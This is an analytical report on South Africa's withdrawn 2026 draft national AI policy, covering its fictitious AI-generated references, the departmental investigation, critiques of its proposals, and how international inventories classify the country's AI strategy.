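One was "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa", supposedly from the second volume of the *AI Policy Journal*. News24 found no evidence that the journal exists, and no article with that title in any major journal.

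Another was an article on legal frameworks for AI by "Burman" and "Sewpersadh" in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal is real, which makes the reference harder to recognise as fake. Its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, told News24 that the journal had published no such article and that nobody named Burman had ever written for it.

The managing editor of a second journal also confirmed that a cited article did not exist, and the editor-in-chief of a third could not find another. News24 quoted Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, who searched for three of the citations without success and then got the same result from an AI tool. His own search is better evidence than the tool's answer, since AI tools can be wrong about whether a paper exists.

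Language models are well known for producing false references like these. They generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, and citations have a regular form that is easy to imitate. Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs an AI centre at North-West University, told News24 that AI tools predict which sources would make a text look credible. A false citation can include plausible authors, a real journal and realistic page numbers even though the article doesn't exist.

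The Department at first played the matter down. It told News24 that it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these did not affect the draft's "substance, integrity or policy direction".

This defence had some merit. The five articles appear only in the list at the end, and none of the draft's 24 footnotes cites them, so deleting them would not have left any sentence without its source. But 22 of the footnotes support general definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning, and the other two support a forecasting method and a quotation from the OECD. The Department cites no evidence in the footnotes for the insurance fund, the regulatory authority or any of the other new bodies. The false references therefore did little damage to the argument, but mainly because the Department had given sources for so few of its proposals.

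### How many references were false

News24 put the number at "at least six" and said it could not establish an exact total. The technology site ITWeb later wrote "as many as six", presenting the minimum as a maximum. DLA Piper reported that at least 10 percent of the academic references were fictitious.

These figures are compatible, but the share depends on which references are counted. Six false references are 9 percent of the 67 in the list. But 28 of the 67 are submissions on the framework, and others are government documents, company reports and news articles. Only about 25 are presented as academic works, even counting textbooks and working papers, and six would be roughly a quarter of those. DLA Piper's figure is therefore correct as a minimum but well below the likely share. The firm may have divided by the whole list.

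News24 printed only five of its six examples of false references. All five are among seven entries in the policy's reference list that give an article title in quotation marks followed by a journal's volume and page numbers. The other two concern accountability in African AI policies and the ethics of AI in South Africa. Their format does not prove that they are false, but anyone completing the count should check them first. If both are false, the total would be seven, or 10.4 percent of the full list.

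### The minister's statement

Malatsi withdrew the draft on Sunday 26 April, the day after News24's report. He posted a statement on X, reproduced in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), that contradicted his Department's first response. He wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that internal questions had confirmed that the draft contained fictitious sources. The "most plausible explanation", he wrote, was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks.

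Malatsi did not claim at this stage to know who had used an AI tool or how. *Malatsi withdraws SA's draft national AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes his promise of "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. In South African public administration, the phrase means holding staff to account for misconduct or poor work, through disciplinary action if necessary.

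In a radio interview, Malatsi admitted that the Department's vigilance had been "insufficient". He also spoke of "a feeling of being misled", according to EWN's *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*, and suggested that the Department had relied on the professional integrity of the draft's contributors.

### The investigation

Moyo (2026) reported in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* that the Department had placed two unnamed officials on precautionary suspension by 1 May. Such a suspension keeps staff away from work during an investigation and is not a finding of guilt.

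The fullest official account came on 26 May, when Malatsi and the Department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, appeared before a parliamentary committee. Jordan-Dyani said two officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft. She and Malatsi both said that using AI was not misconduct in itself, but they were concerned that the officials had not disclosed it during the work and that nobody had verified the sources.

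Jordan-Dyani also said the references came from a Chilean policy document that officials had received, translated from Spanish into English and used as background material. But according to Moonstone, when the committee's chairperson asked whether the false references had passed from the Chilean document into the South African one, she would not confirm it and said the investigation was continuing.

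The references fit that explanation poorly. Four of the five cited articles that News24 listed have "South Africa" in their titles and the fifth has "Africa", so Chilean officials would have had little reason to cite them. An AI tool could have invented them later, perhaps while someone was using it to adapt foreign material to South African conditions, but the Department has not described any such step.

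It is also unclear how much of the draft's main text came from an AI tool. DLA Piper saw the false references as a sign that AI had generated the policy, and McCrindle thought they strongly suggested that a language model had helped draft it. The officials admitted only to editing with ChatGPT. Editing could mean anything from correcting grammar to rewriting whole passages, and false references in a list do not show how extensive it was.

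Members of Parliament doubted that two officials could be responsible for the whole failure. The draft had passed through several stages of review before it reached the Gazette, and some members worried that the Department was using the pair as scapegoats. Malatsi accepted part of the criticism. According to ITWeb, he said there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and that he and his staff had not checked each reference. The Department had no system for detecting undeclared AI use, so it depended on staff to declare it.

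He also told the committee that the problems had become clear only after News24's report prompted internal checks. If Moonstone's date is right, Article One's letter had reached his office by then, so the Department may have missed an earlier warning or not yet acted on it.

Jordan-Dyani expected disciplinary hearings to begin within weeks and the process to finish within 60 days. In mid-June, ITWeb reported that the investigation was still under way. The Department does not appear to have published a result since then, so the public does not know whether the two officials were found responsible or whether anyone senior to them faced action. In September, Malatsi made the admission quoted in the title of Whitehead (2026), *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that he had already promised a new draft by March 2027.

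### The formal withdrawal

Malatsi's post on social media did not cancel the draft policy's notice in the Government Gazette. He signed the formal withdrawal notice on 4 June, the day before SAnews reported Cabinet's approval, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies made the withdrawal effective only from the notice's publication on 12 June.

The deadline for comments had passed two days earlier, so the draft was formally open for the full period the Department had advertised. However, few people had any reason to respond after 26 April.

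### Too many institutions?

The false references do not show whether the policy was sound. Critics of its substance often began with the number of new bodies. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) called for less fragmentation across institutions and sectors. Its AI committee, which studied the draft after publication, also wanted clearer concepts and a more coherent analysis.

The text supports the concern about fragmentation. The ethics board would have dealt with bias and fairness, the regulatory authority would have audited systems for fairness, and the existing Human Rights Commission would have addressed bias. The Department also wanted an independent body to certify high-stakes systems, but did not explain how that body's work would differ from the regulatory authority's. A person refused a loan by an automated system might have had three or four places to complain.

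DLA Piper also questions who would pay for the insurance fund when public finances are already strained. The Department modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, which uses a fuel levy to compensate people injured on the roads. The Department proposed no equivalent levy for AI.

The argument for new bodies is that each existing regulator deals with only part of the problem. The Department argued that the country lacked institutions equipped to deal with algorithmic bias and accountability for automated decisions. DLA Piper considers the commission, ethics board, regulatory authority and ombudsperson sensible in principle, but would build on existing regulators where possible. Since the Department had allowed for shared premises and had not fixed the legal form of every body, it could have merged several of them without abandoning the rest of the policy.

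### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A second criticism is that the policy would have left South Africa reliant on foreign technology companies. The Department recognised the risk and wanted plans to reduce the country's dependence on hardware from the United States and China. It also called for domestic data centres to protect sensitive information.

Yet in the same passage the draft recommended partnerships with international cloud providers and the use of computing capacity abroad, partly to reduce the strain on local electricity supplies. It then introduced the argument for local infrastructure as "a contrary view". Foreign services are quicker to obtain, and DLA Piper notes that South Africa has limited computing capacity and that water and electricity shortages already hold back the economy. Domestic facilities give the government more control but are very expensive. The Department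 did not say which kinds of data or services should stay in the country, so the draft offered little help in choosing between the two.

McCrindle is more concerned with jurisdiction over global technology firms, which he says the draft did not cover even though Google and Meta were already disputing the Information Regulator's authority over them. He slightly overstates this, because the Department did want foreign AI providers to meet local accountability standards. But it did not explain how it would enforce those standards against a company that rejected South African jurisdiction, a problem the Information Regulator already faces.

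McCrindle also asked for copies of the 32 submissions on the framework, including those from Microsoft and Huawei, to see how much influence companies had. The request is reasonable because the reference list shows that the companies took part, but not what they asked for or whether the Department adopted any of it.

### Whether the direction was sound

DLA Piper thought the draft treated AI more as a technology to govern than as an industry to develop. The firm argued that South African companies already build sophisticated AI systems and needed clearer guidance on how the government would support models, computing and infrastructure. It also worried that the measures on job losses could lead the state to interfere in commercial decisions.

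The draft does contain a good deal of support for industry, including grants, tax incentives, computing credits and easier access to government contracts for small firms. But it gives no amounts, dates or conditions, so a start-up could not have planned around this support. The concern about job losses has less basis in the text. The Department mostly proposed retraining and research into which industries AI would affect, and did not propose to stop employers from replacing workers.

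Others defended the general approach. Mzekandaba reports that Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general in the Department, presented the six pillars as a cohesive vision that balanced innovation with inclusion. DLA Piper agreed with the emphasis on accountability and on explaining automated decisions, and called the draft's publication a significant step. ASSAf, which did not reject the policy's aims, saw the withdrawal as a chance to produce a stronger version with independent expert review and better evidence.

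This qualified support is reasonable. Risk-based rules spare low-risk uses unnecessary burdens, and starting with the greatest dangers makes sense for a government with limited staff. The Department also tied the policy to rights that the Constitution already protects, which gave it a firmer basis than newly written ethical principles would have.

The Department often endorsed several directions at once. It described four approaches to policy, each with a different priority (ethics, flexible regulation, economic growth or international alignment), and concluded that combining all four would be ideal. It acknowledged that strict ethical rules could slow innovation and that a focus on growth could worsen inequality, but it gave no general rule for choosing between these aims when they conflicted.

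The draft policy gave conflicting guidance on personal data. In the privacy section, the Department wanted organisations to collect as little personal data as possible and to use it only for specified purposes. In the section on start-ups, it wrote that local personal data "must be treated as a public good" because of its commercial value. A company deciding whether to train a model on customer records could have found support in the draft for either choice.

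## Whether the withdrawal explains the omission

The World Bank team, McLeod at the technology site TechCentral and Whitehead at iAfrica all attribute the omission to the withdrawal. Whitehead puts it most strongly, calling the omission "a direct consequence".

The agreement between the two articles adds little evidence, because both journalists probably took the explanation from the World Bank's note. Both articles came out on the day of the Report, Whitehead's about two and a half hours after McLeod's. Whitehead's headline is also imprecise in describing South Africa as "left off" the map, since the country appears there in one of the two colours for economies without a published strategy.

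### Reaction in South Africa

Channel Africa's *AI could accelerate developing economies* also covered the Report, but led with the World Bank's claim that AI could help poorer countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

Solly Malatsi, the minister who withdrew the draft, gave TechCentral an interview that appeared the day after the Report. *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that he rejected the idea that South Africa must align with Washington or Beijing. iAfrica tagged its version, Whitehead's *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI* (2026), with the Report's title, but that article also leads with the choice between American and Chinese technology. The government does not appear to have commented publicly on the map.

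The closest thing to an official reaction came in September from the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana. *Godongwana tears into his own government's ICT policy drift* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports his complaint that workshops had replaced delivery. He cited the missing AI strategy and delays in digital migration (the switch from analogue to digital television). He was complaining about slowness rather than false references, and slowness explains the omission better than the withdrawal does.

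### If the draft had stayed in place

Even if nobody had noticed the false references and Malatsi had left the draft in place, the public could have commented until 10 June 2026, 20 days before the end of the map's cut-off month. In those 20 days the Department would have had to read the submissions, revise the text, take it back through the government's committees and obtain Cabinet's final approval. The Department had taken about 20 months to get from the 2024 framework to the draft. The latest target for adoption was the end of March 2027.

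South Africa would therefore almost certainly have had a complete but unadopted draft in June 2026. The World Bank team classifies near-final drafts as strategies in preparation.

| Course of events | Position in June 2026 | Category under the team's stated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cabinet adopts a final policy by March 2026, as the draft's own schedule envisaged | A finished policy | Economy with a national AI strategy |
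| The draft stays in place | A full draft, with comments just closed | Strategy in preparation |
| The minister withdraws the draft, as he did | A new draft planned | Probably strategy in preparation |

Under the stated rule, South Africa would have lacked a strategy even without the withdrawal, because the Department had fallen behind its own schedule. If it had kept to that schedule, the country could have qualified with about three months to spare. Instead, the Department published the draft in April. By the time News24 reported the false references two weeks later, South Africa had almost no chance of adopting a policy before the cut-off.

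### Whether the team might have counted the draft

One reason to accept the World Bank team's explanation is its wording. The team said it left South Africa out "because of the withdrawal", which suggests that it would otherwise have counted the draft. If the team had considered the text unfinished all along, it could have written that the country had only a draft.

The draft also fits the definition of a strategy fairly well. It was a stand-alone government document with a vision for the whole country and a three-year plan, and anyone could read all 86 pages online. The definition does not mention cabinet approval. The team requires a "published" strategy, and the Department had published the draft in the Government Gazette.

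The draft was also substantial. The Substack post *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment* calls it "not a lightweight document" and describes several years of consultation with government, universities and industry. Its author, racheladamsward, took part in those consultations and so has some stake in defending the result, but the post's comparison with governments that rushed out strategies and then struggled to implement them is fair. South Africa's draft may well have contained more than some of the finished strategies on the map.

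The team also made exceptions to its definition for sector-based strategies from Lebanon and Switzerland, so it might have made one for a long and detailed draft.

The main problem with this argument is that if posting the full text made a draft a published strategy, the "in preparation" category would lose many of its clearest cases. The team needed some way of knowing that a near-final draft existed, and drafts that governments have posted for comment are the easiest to find. The Department also called its own text a "point of departure", which is an odd description of a finished strategy.

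The team may have had a simpler reason for the note. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026 Regional Consultation in Africa* (2026) describes a meeting in Pretoria from 18 to 20 March 2026, which an institute at the University of Pretoria co-hosted. Cabinet first approved the draft for comment on 25 March, five days after the meeting ended. People involved in the Report may have known that a South African policy was close, and the withdrawal then made international news. Many readers would have expected to find the country among those with a strategy. The team could have added the note for them without deciding how it would have classified the draft.

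On balance, the stated rule is better evidence than the wording of one sentence in the note. The team defined its categories for every country, and "because of" may be a loose way of saying that the policy readers have heard about is not in force. It is still possible that the team would have applied the rule generously.

### Countries that could settle the matter

The best test would be another country whose full draft was open for comment in June 2026. If the team counted that country as having a strategy, it would probably have counted South Africa too if not for the withdrawal.

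Bangladesh is one candidate, since the World Bank team describes its AI policy as a draft. Nigeria is another. In March 2026 its communications minister, Bosun Tijani, announced that the national AI strategy was "no longer a draft" and that he expected final legislative approval within two weeks. But Nairametrics' *South Africa withdraws draft AI policy over fake AI-generated references* (2026) reported in late April that approval was still pending. Tijani sat on the Report's high-level advisory panel, so the team could easily have checked the strategy's status.

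The team's note does not mention Nigeria or Bangladesh, and their categories on the map remain unconfirmed. Nigeria would be an imperfect test anyway, because legislators may have approved its strategy in May or June. It also has a stronger case for inclusion, since its minister calls the strategy fully developed, while South Africa's department calls its own draft a work in progress. Bangladesh is the closer match if its full draft was online at the cut-off.

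The team states that Rwanda is the only one of the 25 low-income countries with a published strategy, which allows a test of whether it counted drafts without relying on the map's colours. If another low-income country had a complete government draft online in June 2026, that would show that the team did not count such drafts. The Malawian document that the team left out might be such a draft, but the team could have had other reasons for excluding it.

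### "In preparation" or "no strategy"

South Africa's own category is also unconfirmed, because the note's wording fits both remaining categories and only the map's shading would settle the matter.

Under the rule, South Africa appears to belong in the "in preparation" category, which begins with the early stages of consultation. The country was well past that point. The Department had consulted on the 2024 framework, and Cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the draft. The government had also set a target date before the cut-off. On 27 May, Bankole (2026) reported in *South Africa's Role in the Broader Conversation About AI in Government* that the government had postponed the policy until January 2027, a date that has since slipped to March.

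The team's category covers strategies "under development" and does not require a public text, so labelling South Africa "no strategy in place" would be a harsh reading of the team's rule. There is some case for that label, because after 12 June the country had no current draft and no open consultation, and a promise to write a new draft is weaker evidence of progress than an actual text. A cautious compiler might have waited for the new draft.

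How far the withdrawal explains South Africa's place on the map depends on the country's colour. If the team classed the country as "in preparation", the withdrawal probably changed only the wording of the note. If the team chose "no strategy in place", the withdrawal probably lowered South Africa by one category. Whitehead's "direct consequence" would then be partly right, although the country would still not have had a strategy if the draft had not been withdrawn.

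### Whether the 2024 framework could have qualified

Malatsi withdrew the draft policy but not the framework on which the Department had based it, so the World Bank team could still have counted the framework in June 2026.

The framework meets several parts of the test. A government department issued it as a separate document, and the OECD describes a broad national scope that covers the digital divide, outdated regulation, and opportunities in healthcare, farming, education, finance and public administration. The word "framework" in the title did not necessarily disqualify it. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), a comparison of strategies from around the world, includes documents with titles such as "policy frameworks" if they meet its criteria.

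The framework is weakest as an action plan. According to the OECD, it was meant as a foundation for future AI regulations and possibly an AI Act, which is not yet a set of steps with dates and responsible bodies. The Department added its three-year timetable only in the draft policy. In November 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised a national AI action plan within 90 days (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*), so the government evidently did not think it already had an adequate one.

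Researchers have reached different conclusions. The OECD's summary calls the framework "the strategy". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) includes South Africa in a table of African national AI strategies, presumably because of either the framework or the draft. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), by contrast, names the withdrawn draft as the country's only candidate, based on an expert-verified search of South African laws, guidance and strategy documents. That study looked for provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks), so its result does not show that the framework fails to qualify as a strategy.

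The framework probably falls short of the World Bank team's definition, though less clearly than the note suggests. The team does not mention the framework, so it is unclear whether they rejected it or overlooked it.

The team's explanation could be literally true if Radu counted the framework. When her dataset ended in June 2025, the framework existed but the draft did not. If she counted the framework, South Africa would have been on the list that the World Bank team inherited, and the team might have removed it after learning of the withdrawal. The withdrawal would then have caused the omission, but through a mistake, because the framework was still in place. If Radu did not count the framework, South Africa was not on the list, so the team could not have removed it.

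### Losing a strategy and never adopting one

Much of the coverage gives the impression that South Africa had an AI policy and lost it. McLeod's headline refers to an "AI policy collapse", and Reuters reported that the country had withdrawn its "AI policy". Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) also omits "draft" from its headline, although the article reports that the Department had released a draft for public comment. Even the government's news agency announced that Cabinet had approved the "withdrawal of AI policy".

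More careful accounts describe a policy that never took effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records that the draft was withdrawn "before adoption". DLA Piper treated the draft as a step towards having a policy, writing that it was expected to lead to South Africa joining Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia, which had already adopted national AI policies.

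South Africa had no adopted AI policy in March 2026 or in June, so the withdrawal did not take away goals its ministries had agreed on or rules its companies had planned around, as cancelling a working strategy might have. On the map, the country therefore belongs with the many middle-income economies that have not yet finished a first strategy.

Because of the withdrawal, the replacement will reach the public at least eleven months after the first draft did. If the Department had kept the first draft and met its target, South Africa would have had an adopted policy by the end of March 2027. The delay therefore did not affect a map with a June 2026 cut-off, but it could affect a later one. A map drawn in June 2027 would probably show South Africa without an adopted policy, and the withdrawal would then be a good explanation.

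## How other inventories count strategies and classify South Africa

The OECD and Stanford University also keep lists of national AI strategies. The latest edition of each list places South Africa among the countries still working on a strategy, and neither mentions the withdrawal.

### The OECD's African table

The OECD published its table in a case study of AI governance in Africa, which followed a workshop in Nairobi on 10 and 11 March 2026 for officials from 12 African countries. The table sorts the countries into three categories and gives a year for most of them.

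| OECD category | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Early movers | 2018: Mauritius. 2020: Egypt. 2022: Rwanda, Tunisia |
| Recent adopters | 2023: Benin, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe. 2024: Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia. 2025: Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria. 2026: Zimbabwe |
| Policy framework, strategy under development | 2024: South Africa. 2025: Lesotho. No year: Togo, Uganda |

Two countries appear twice. Zimbabwe appears as a recent adopter in both 2023 and 2026, and the earlier date is probably a mistake. The only Zimbabwean strategy that the OECD cites is from 2026, and Onunwa and Shehu found that the country was still drafting its strategy in October 2025. Lesotho appears both as a recent adopter and as a country with a strategy under development. Its entry is based on a policy with an implementation plan, which could fit either category.

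The OECD credits 17 African countries with a strategy, counting each country once, or 16 without Lesotho. That is less than a third of the continent's 54 countries, so South Africa is among the majority without one.

The third category is probably incomplete. The OECD learned about Togo and Uganda at the Nairobi workshop, and countries that sent nobody may have been less likely to be listed. Namibia and Botswana were both drafting strategies in October 2025, according to Onunwa and Shehu, but neither is in the table.

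A second table in the same case study could mislead readers about South Africa. In it, the OECD sorts examples of national AI initiatives into two columns, early movers and recent adopters, and lists South Africa's data protection law and its Centre for AI Research under recent adopters. That column also includes Togo, Uganda and Rwanda, although the OECD classes Rwanda as an early mover in the first table. The recent adopters column seems to hold whatever did not go in the other one, so South Africa's place in it is not evidence that the OECD thinks the country has adopted a strategy.

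### Whether the OECD took account of the withdrawal

The OECD based its table on information available "as of April 2026", the month South Africa published and withdrew its draft. The OECD cites neither the draft nor the withdrawal. The year beside South Africa's name is 2024, the year of the framework, which is the only South African policy document in the OECD's reading list.

The classification would have been correct on any day of that month. South Africa had a framework throughout, along with an unpublished draft before 10 April, a public draft until 26 April, and a promise to rewrite the draft after that. The table therefore does not show whether its compilers knew about the withdrawal.

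In its online policy database the OECD calls the framework "the strategy", but in the table it treats South Africa's strategy as unfinished. The table is the better guide to the OECD's view, because its compilers had to choose between a category for adopted strategies and one for frameworks.

### Stanford's AI Index and Oxford Insights

*Policy and Governance* (2026) is a chapter of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It maps national strategies by year of adoption, with separate colours for countries that are developing one and countries that have none. The text lists Mexico and South Africa as having strategies "already under development". The chapter doesn't give a worldwide total of strategies.

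The 2026 AI Index came out on 13 April and covers developments in 2025, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). Stanford HAI therefore classified South Africa using evidence from before the draft policy was public.

Stanford HAI bases its data on strategies partly on the work of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The consultancy's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 governments on how well they can use AI to benefit the public. It counts 29 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa with strategies "in place or under development", a group that combines two of the World Bank team's categories.

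South Africa ranks 65th in the world and first in Sub-Saharan Africa on the index, but it scores only 43 out of 100 for policy capacity, which measures whether a government has a clear national vision for AI, commits resources to it and cooperates internationally. Twelve of the 17 countries that the OECD counts as adopters score higher, and five score lower. A middling score is roughly what one would expect for a country with a framework but no strategy, but it is weak evidence because the score combines several things. Tunisia, for example, scores only 19.5 despite having a strategy that the OECD dates to 2022.

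Oxford Insights first published the index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and rankings and replaced it in January, so it is worth checking the version before quoting these figures.

### How 75 strategies became 89

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2024), the equivalent chapter from two years earlier, is out of date but names every country it counts. By January 2024, 75 governments had released a strategy, starting with Canada in March 2017, and another 14 were developing one. South Africa is on neither list. Stanford HAI warned that it might have missed some strategies, but it probably did not overlook a published South African document, since the Department did not issue the framework until August 2024.

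UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, took its figures from that edition. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) gives a total of 89 national AI strategies by the end of 2023, only six of them from the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies.

The total of 89 equals the sum of Stanford HAI's 75 released strategies and 14 unfinished ones. The count of six least developed countries also suggests that the total includes unfinished strategies. Stanford HAI listed released strategies for five of them (Bangladesh, Benin, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone). The sixth must be Senegal, whose strategy Stanford HAI listed as still in development.

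UNCTAD therefore appears to have counted unfinished strategies as strategies. On that method, South Africa would have one now.

The lists compare as follows.

| Compiler | Information up to | What the count includes | Total | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Bank | June 2026 | Published strategies with the full text online | More than 80 | Not counted |
| OECD | April 2026 | Adopted strategies, Africa only | 17 | Framework, strategy under development |
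| Stanford HAI, 2026 | End of 2025 | Published strategies | None given | Strategy under development |
| Iida and colleagues | 2025 | Strategies in place or under development, Sub-Saharan Africa only | 29 | 43 out of 100 for policy capacity |
| Onunwa and Shehu | October 2025 | Published or drafted strategies in 20 African countries | More than half | Grouped with Mauritius and Ghana |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | January 2024 | Released strategies | 75, plus 14 in development | On neither list |
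| UNCTAD | End of 2023 | Apparently released and unfinished strategies | 89 | Not counted |

### Why the totals differ

The treatment of drafts is the easiest difference between inventories to measure, since drafts account for 14 of UNCTAD's 89 entries. Drafts can also end up on a list meant to exclude them. The OECD counts Mauritania as having adopted a strategy in 2024, but the file it links to has "Draft April-2024" in its name. The government may have posted the final text under an old file name, but a compiler would have to read the document to find out.

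Compilers also disagree about plans that cover more than AI. Tonga and the Solomon Islands address AI within broader digital strategies, which Iida and colleagues do not count as national AI strategies. Stanford HAI recorded a Sierra Leonean AI strategy from 2019, but that document was probably a general plan for innovation and digital technology. Onunwa and Shehu list Sierra Leone among the countries that had released no AI policy or roadmap by October 2025.

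A country with an old strategy can lose its place on a list without a public withdrawal like South Africa's. In its 2024 edition, Stanford HAI listed Mexico as having released a strategy in 2018, but two years later it described Mexico's strategy as under development. It does not explain the change, but the most likely reason is that the 2018 document no longer counted.

Some totals have no clear counting rule. *How governments are driving AI adoption for economic growth*, an undated post on the OECD's AI website that promotes a Google report, gives a total of nearly 70 countries with national AI strategies and policies. The post cites investment figures for 2024, so it is more recent than Stanford HAI's count of 75, yet its total is lower. The OECD also says its policy database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. That figure is close to the World Bank's total, but it is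 not a count of strategies, and the database includes UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an international text from 2021.

Counts also depend on cut-off dates, because governments keep publishing strategies. The OECD credits nine African countries with strategies that Stanford HAI did not list as released in January 2024: Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. At least six countries outside Africa have also released strategies since then: Costa Rica, Jamaica, Nepal and Sri Lanka, according to Stanford HAI; New Zealand, according to Iida and colleagues; and Uzbekistan, according to the Tashkent Times' summary of Oxford Insights' 2024 index.

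Those 15 would bring Stanford HAI's 75 to 90. If the World Bank's "more than 80" means fewer than 90, its list must leave out some countries that were on Stanford HAI's 2024 list. Sierra Leone and North Korea are two of them, because both are low-income and the only low-income country on the World Bank's list is Rwanda. The World Bank's rule therefore seems stricter in practice as well as on paper.

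### Ethiopia on two lists

Stanford HAI recorded Ethiopia's strategy as released in 2023, while the OECD puts its adoption in 2024. For several months, Ethiopia therefore had a strategy by Stanford HAI's dating but not by the OECD's.

In its summary of Oxford Insights' 2023 index, the technology site ICTworks said Ethiopia had announced work on a draft. It expected more African strategies to follow the next year. Ethiopia's government formally adopted its national AI policy in June 2024, according to Onunwa and Shehu. That was about five months after Stanford HAI finished its list in January 2024.

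Stanford HAI probably counted a draft or an announcement. Its sources included news reports, and reporters often describe the launch of a draft much as they would the launch of a final policy. If this was an error, it disappeared once Ethiopia's government adopted the policy, and both lists now show the country as having a strategy.

South Africa's draft could have entered a list in the same way. A compiler who mistook the Gazette notice of 10 April for a finished policy would have listed the country as having a strategy and had to remove the entry 16 days later.

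### South Africa and earlier adopters

The five countries below all have strategies on the OECD's list. Other compilers give different years for most of them.

| Country | Year on the OECD's list | Year elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mauritius | 2018 | 2018 (Stanford HAI) |
| Egypt | 2020 | 2019 (Stanford HAI) |
| Rwanda | 2022 | 2023 (Stanford HAI) |
| Kenya | 2025 | 2025 (Onunwa and Shehu) |
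| Nigeria | 2025 | 2024 (Tashkent Times) |
| South Africa | Not adopted | Not adopted |

The one-year differences for Egypt and Rwanda do not affect the order. They may arise because some sources use the year on the document and others use the year the government approved or launched it. Stanford HAI dates Ghana's strategy to 2022, the OECD to 2023, and the Tashkent Times' summary of Oxford Insights to 2024.

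Nigeria's adoption date is the least certain. The OECD recorded its strategy as adopted in 2025, but Nairametrics reported in late April 2026 that it was still awaiting final approval. The OECD evidently does not require final approval in every case. It can still defensibly treat South Africa differently, because Nigeria had published a document it called its national strategy, while South Africa had published a framework.

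The new South African text will not be public before March 2027, so the country cannot adopt a policy until at least nine years after Mauritius and two years after Kenya. Kenya's strategy also took a long time. Stanford HAI listed it as in development from 2022, and the government launched it in March 2025. South Africa would roughly match Kenya's pace if it adopted a policy by August 2027, three years after its 2024 framework.

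### Which statements depend on the list

The World Bank's map, the OECD's table and both editions of the AI Index are the inventories that separate finished strategies from unfinished ones, and none of them lists South Africa's as finished. It is safe to say that South Africa has no adopted national AI strategy and that Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda already have one.

The agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Stanford HAI builds on Oxford Insights' data, UNCTAD reused Stanford HAI's, and Radu, whose work underlies the World Bank's map, drew on the OECD's, so an early mistake could appear in several of them. But the OECD's table and Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter appear to rest on separate research, and both give the same result for South Africa.

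Only Stanford HAI's 2024 list, which predates the framework, fits the claim that South Africa has "no strategy in place" and is not preparing one. South Africa has had a strategy since 2024 only if the framework counts as one. Onunwa and Shehu come closest to treating it that way. They group South Africa with Mauritius and Ghana for continuity of policy, rather than with Namibia, Botswana and Zimbabwe, which they describe as still drafting.

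Only the World Bank team gives the withdrawal as a reason for South Africa's absence. Stanford HAI had already classified the country's strategy as unfinished using evidence from 2025, before any draft was public.

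## What difference a published strategy makes

What South Africa loses while it has no national AI strategy depends on what published strategies do. Many publications describe the intended effects of these strategies, but very few measure the actual effects.

Scholars see national strategies as documents that set priorities, allocate resources and signal who the state expects to benefit from AI, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of Canada's latest strategy. Supporters of a strategy usually have four effects in mind:

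- **Coordination.** AI falls under education, health, energy, trade and finance ministries at once. With a shared plan, each ministry knows its own task and who settles disagreements.
- **Budgets.** A minister who has publicly committed to a programme has a stronger claim on the treasury, and outsiders can check whether the money followed.
- **Investment.** A company considering a data centre or a local office can see what the government plans to build, buy and regulate.
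- **Regulation.** Banking, health and telecoms regulators can work from common definitions and priorities.

### Ministries and budgets

The World Bank's handbook for policy makers, *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bergman and Appaya 2025), says that national strategies work best where there is already some central leadership and agreement between levels of government. If this is right, a government needs to be fairly well coordinated before a strategy can do much good.

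The OECD found that African countries with strategies still struggle to carry them out. Clear mandates, cooperation between ministries and monitoring are only emerging in most of the continent. Richer governments have the same problem, though it is milder. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* summarises a review of 36 OECD members and eight candidate countries, which found that governments set direction better than they implement and monitor their plans. The same ministries might have cooperated even less without a strategy.

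A strategy does not release money by itself. In South Africa, Parliament has to approve the spending. A published strategy is not a reliable sign of funding either, since Radu found that some strategies barely mention financial support for businesses.

The evidence is better on what happens when governments do spend. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, uses data on AI patents and national AI policies in 42 countries. It compares how inventors' work changed after their government adopted a policy with how it changed over the same period in countries without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups.

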